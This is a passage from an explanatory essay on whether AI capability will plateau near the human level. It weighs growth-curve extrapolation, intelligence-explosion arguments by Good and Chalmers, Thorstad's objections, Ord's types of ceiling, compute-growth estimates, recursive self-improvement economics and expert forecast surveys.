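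The failures of judgment are harder to interpret. Developers have improved models in mathematics and coding largely through reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and dependable way to tell good work from bad. Nobody has one for choosing a research question. If that fully explains the failures, models may keep improving at such work, though more slowly than at coding, as developers find better ways to grade it. It's also possible that models learn judgment mainly by imitating people, in which case they might level off near the ability of the people they imitate. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI but finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. METR's results on judgment come from a single round of testing. METR would have to give the same tasks to several later generations of models to tell slow improvement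 from a plateau.

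## Forecasts from growth models and from experts

A long record of growth can help show whether a ceiling is near, because the growth of many quantities slows gradually as they approach a limit. If AI had a ceiling near the human level, its progress should slow noticeably on the way there. In the logistic equation for S-shaped growth, the relative growth rate is k × (1 − A/K), where A is capability and K is the ceiling. The rate is close to k when A is far below K and falls as A approaches K.

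Suppose the human level is 100 on some scale. A ceiling at 1,000 lowers growth at the human level by only 10%, while a ceiling at 200 halves it.

| Capability | Growth, ceiling at 200 | Growth, ceiling at 1,000 | Growth, ceiling at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% of k | 99% of k | 99.9% of k |
| 50 | 75% of k | 95% of k | 99.5% of k |
| 100 (human level) | 50% of k | 90% of k | 99% of k |
| 150 | 25% of k | 85% of k | 98.5% of k |

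Steady growth up to the human level would be good evidence against a ceiling at 200, because that ceiling would have halved the growth rate by then, which would be easy to notice. It would be almost no evidence against a ceiling at 1,000, which would have slowed growth by only 10%, because measurements of AI are too rough to detect so small a change. The main series of test results show no slowdown so far, which is evidence against a nearby ceiling in the abilities they cover.

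But the slowdown may be abrupt. Ord notes that the drag on growth can take many forms, as long as it starts small and eventually offsets the growth. If the drag rises with the fourth power of A/K, for instance, the growth rate at half the ceiling is still 94% of k, and a forecaster would see nothing unusual. A shortage of training data might work like this, since it has little effect until developers have used most of the data.

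The inference also depends on the scale. Suppose capability rises by the same number of points every year, as it does on Epoch's index. Relative growth at 100 points is then half of what it was at 50. Putting those two rates into the logistic formula gives a ceiling of 150, even though the yearly gain has not shrunk. Epoch's index also has an arbitrary zero, so relative growth on it is meaningless. The logistic test works only on a scale where capability would grow exponentially if nothing held it back, and nobody knows which scale that is.

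Extrapolation has failed badly before. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1909, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

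Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. On this view, any limit on language models would apply only to that method, and the next method would get past it. This has often happened in computing, but that doesn't guarantee it will happen again. Fisher and Severini conclude that much of the disagreement about AI's future comes from such assumptions about how technology will develop rather than from technical facts.

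### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued for superintelligence without extrapolating trends. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

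Chalmers turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he means within decades, and he again makes an exception for disasters and for deliberate decisions to stop.

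Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible, since developers can nearly always improve a program or train it for longer. Chalmers says one could deny this by claiming that humans are already at a peak of possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to end exactly at our own level. He finds neither claim very plausible.

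He was writing in 2010, before language models. His opponents can now use the human-data hypothesis to explain what would otherwise be a strange coincidence, since a method that works by imitating people may stop being extendible at about their level. His premise is more likely to hold for methods that learn from checked results, such as the self-play that produced AlphaGo Zero.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. Both series start with a 10% gain, so the first success at self-improvement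 would not show which one AI was following.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It requires only an ability that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities, such as doing science, would grow too only if they were closely enough connected to the first. This seriously limits the argument, because AI's programming ability and judgment have not improved together.

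### Thorstad's objections

The fullest philosophical reply is David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that it will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He first argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18. Anyone who predicts growth this fast should have to meet that standard. It applies less to the claim that machines will pass the human level at an ordinary pace, and people who expect progress to stop exactly at that level need evidence too.

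Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves. But chips kept improving over that period because companies put far more effort into research. Developers who could copy AI researchers cheaply could increase their research effort in the same way, at least until some other resource ran short.

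His third reason is bottlenecks. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast, and a year's work would still take about five weeks. His fourth reason is physical. The smallest transistors were already only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These obstacles are real, but the known physical limits on computing are so far above the brain that they give little reason to expect a ceiling near the human level.

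Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

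The chess example is weaker than it looks. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's odds of winning. Between 1957 and 2006, chess programs' ratings grew roughly linearly, but their odds against any fixed opponent grew exponentially, by a factor of about 180,000. Thorstad can still reply that the argument depends on the ability to design better AI, which neither scale measures.

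Thorstad is also right that proportionality has little direct support. Chalmers illustrates it with the mathematician Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet that was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Turing's advantage as a designer may also have been enormous, since many equally intelligent people of his time could not have designed a computer.

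Bostrom's version of the argument has a similar problem. In his model, the rate of progress is the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Growth becomes explosive if recalcitrance falls as the system gets more intelligent. To support this, he assumes that computers have doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort put into improving chips was growing fast.

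Thorstad's objections make a sudden explosion considerably less likely than Good thought, but they don't suggest that progress will end near the human level. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and most of his objections would slow growth rather than stop it. A system could still meet the DeepMind group's definition of superintelligence after decades of slowing progress.

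### Where an explosion would end

Even if AI improved itself explosively, it might stop well short of the greatest possible intelligence. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that people often confuse with one another. They differ in what, if anything, could raise them.

| What sets the ceiling | Example | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | An ideal reasoner still needs experiments and can lose an unbalanced game | Nothing |
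| Resources | The solar system has only one star | Expansion to other stars, which is slow |
| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limit | A different kind of computer |
| Method | The best possible neural network may waste most of its computing | A different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Some knowledge is hard to put into words | New records and measurements |
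| The starting system | The first self-improving AI may get stuck early | A fresh start from another design |

The last three could easily lie near the human level, because they depend on what people have built and written down. A plateau there would therefore not show that machines had reached the limit of intelligence. It might last for months or decades, depending on how hard it was to find a better method. Ord adds that explosions that start from different systems may end at different levels.

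His main mathematical point is about how long one round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no round can take less than three months, because training and experiments take time, the first four doublings take 45 months, and after four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed grows 16-fold every year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

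Ord considers a minimum of this kind very likely. He thinks progress might then accelerate for a while as AI takes over the research, settle into fast exponential growth, and later level off. The acceleration would not show how high the ceiling is, because it comes from shorter generation times and can occur far below a ceiling or fairly close to one. He also warns that a slower process can be dangerous, since even if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

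### How fast the inputs are growing

Genewein and colleagues base their outlook on the growth of effective compute, which they calculate by multiplying three yearly rates:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

Rounded down to tenfold a year, this growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion over a decade. Each rate behind the estimate is uncertain, so the true total could be higher or lower. The estimate is close to the 10.7 that John Crox found when he checked an earlier forecasting model.

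Investment is the least sustainable of the three. Ten years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by about 9,500. Spending that started at $100 billion a year would reach several times the annual output of the world economy. If investment stopped growing and the other two rates continued, effective compute would still rise by a factor of about 3 million in ten years. But those rates may not continue, because researchers have relied on growing amounts of computing to find and test better algorithms.

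Nobody can yet confidently predict how much ability a given increase in effective compute will produce. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, ability rises one step a year if each equal step takes ten times as much computing as the last, or tenfold a year if ability is proportional to computing. Genewein and colleagues say that progress could be anywhere between the two, or faster if AI speeds up research. They also see several possible obstacles. High-quality data could run out, although models might generate their own. More advanced systems might need so much computing that developers could run only a few. Current methods might also reach their limits by the end of the decade.

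Computing costs would probably keep falling even if AI ability stopped improving. If they fell by a factor of four each year, which is a conservative rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Developers could therefore afford to run more and more copies of the systems they already had.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to measure the feedback on which Good's argument depends. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their basic condition adds up two effects of better algorithms on the pace of further discoveries:

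direct effect + (effect on AI's capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The direct effect is usually well below 1, because easy ideas run out. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress with fixed inputs would gradually slow down. If the same gain in capability sped up research twice as much, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

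Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the feedback to be self-sustaining, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups that engineers report suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a year's progress would make research about 3.3 times as productive at 9% a point, compared with about seven times at 15%. They therefore conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, but is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

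Both figures are rough. Estimates of how much algorithms improve each year range from about 3 times to 10 times, and there is no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers. Reports from engineers can also be misleading. In early 2025, METR timed experienced programmers and found that they took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Agents have improved a lot since then, so that result doesn't describe the tools of 2026, but it is a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

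Progress might also speed up only temporarily. AI may be good at improving only some parts of AI development, and some of those parts have little room left for improvement. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Experiments can also hold up research, because even cleverer researchers would have to wait for chips to run them on. By one estimate, only 10% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments.

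Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at optimising code while its judgment hardly improved, perhaps because nobody had the data to train that judgment. An explosion could then happen and still leave machines below human level at much of what people do. METR's finding that models improve quickly on checkable tasks but do poorly on open-ended ones makes this outcome realistic.

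The human level has no special role in these models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress with how quickly further progress gets harder. It finds that the switch to self-amplifying growth need not happen at any particular level of capability. Several companies that learn from each other's improvements can make the switch together even if none would make it alone, and rising difficulty can later end the self-amplification. So AI could start to amplify its own progress before it reaches the human level, or pass that level without self-amplification ever starting.

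### What experts expect

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. In late 2023, it asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's forecast of 2060.

The wording of the question mattered even more. AI Impacts asked some of the 2023 participants when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and their answers didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

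*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. It defines AGI as a system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a far higher standard than matching the median adult. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

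Few surveys have asked how long machines would take to get from the human level to far beyond it. A draft of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) cites a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a probability above 40% to a weakened form of the argument for an intelligence explosion. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching the human level.

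Most researchers in that survey thought it more likely than not that machines would go far beyond people within a generation, though probably not immediately. The other 40% includes slow progress that would take 50 years and ceilings somewhat above the human level but below "vastly better", as well as a ceiling near the human level.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence that many researchers expected current methods to fall short of AGI. People sometimes cite it as evidence that AI is about to stall, but the question didn't cover whether new methods would get further. Respondents may also have disagreed about which methods counted as current, and they answered before most of the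 recent gains from reinforcement learning.

### How well such forecasts have done

Long-range forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that in 1996 a young Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts.

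This record has a built-in bias, however. Until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proved too early but not too late. The failed forecasts are good evidence that the forecasters were overconfident, but they don't show that today's forecasts are too early, since the record would look the same if AGI were to arrive tomorrow.

Forecasts of AI performance on specific tests can be too high or too low, and many recent ones have been too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached it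 in July 2025. The Institute said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Some recent forecasts have also been wrong in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Programs have learned to read many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work involves much more than reading images.

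Forecasters have underestimated how quickly machines would master well-defined tests and overestimated how much of a person's work those machines could then do. A forecaster who predicts an earlier date for AGI each time a machine masters a test may therefore be correcting for the first error while repeating the second.

Predictions of a ceiling also have a short track record. Models have gone well past the level where Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that they would stall, and have come a long way towards the open-ended conversation that Landgrebe and Smith ruled out. Both predicted limits were below the human level. Nobody has yet seen a general-purpose system improve from the human level upwards on most tasks, so forecasts about that range, including the 60% in the 2022 survey, are untested opinions.
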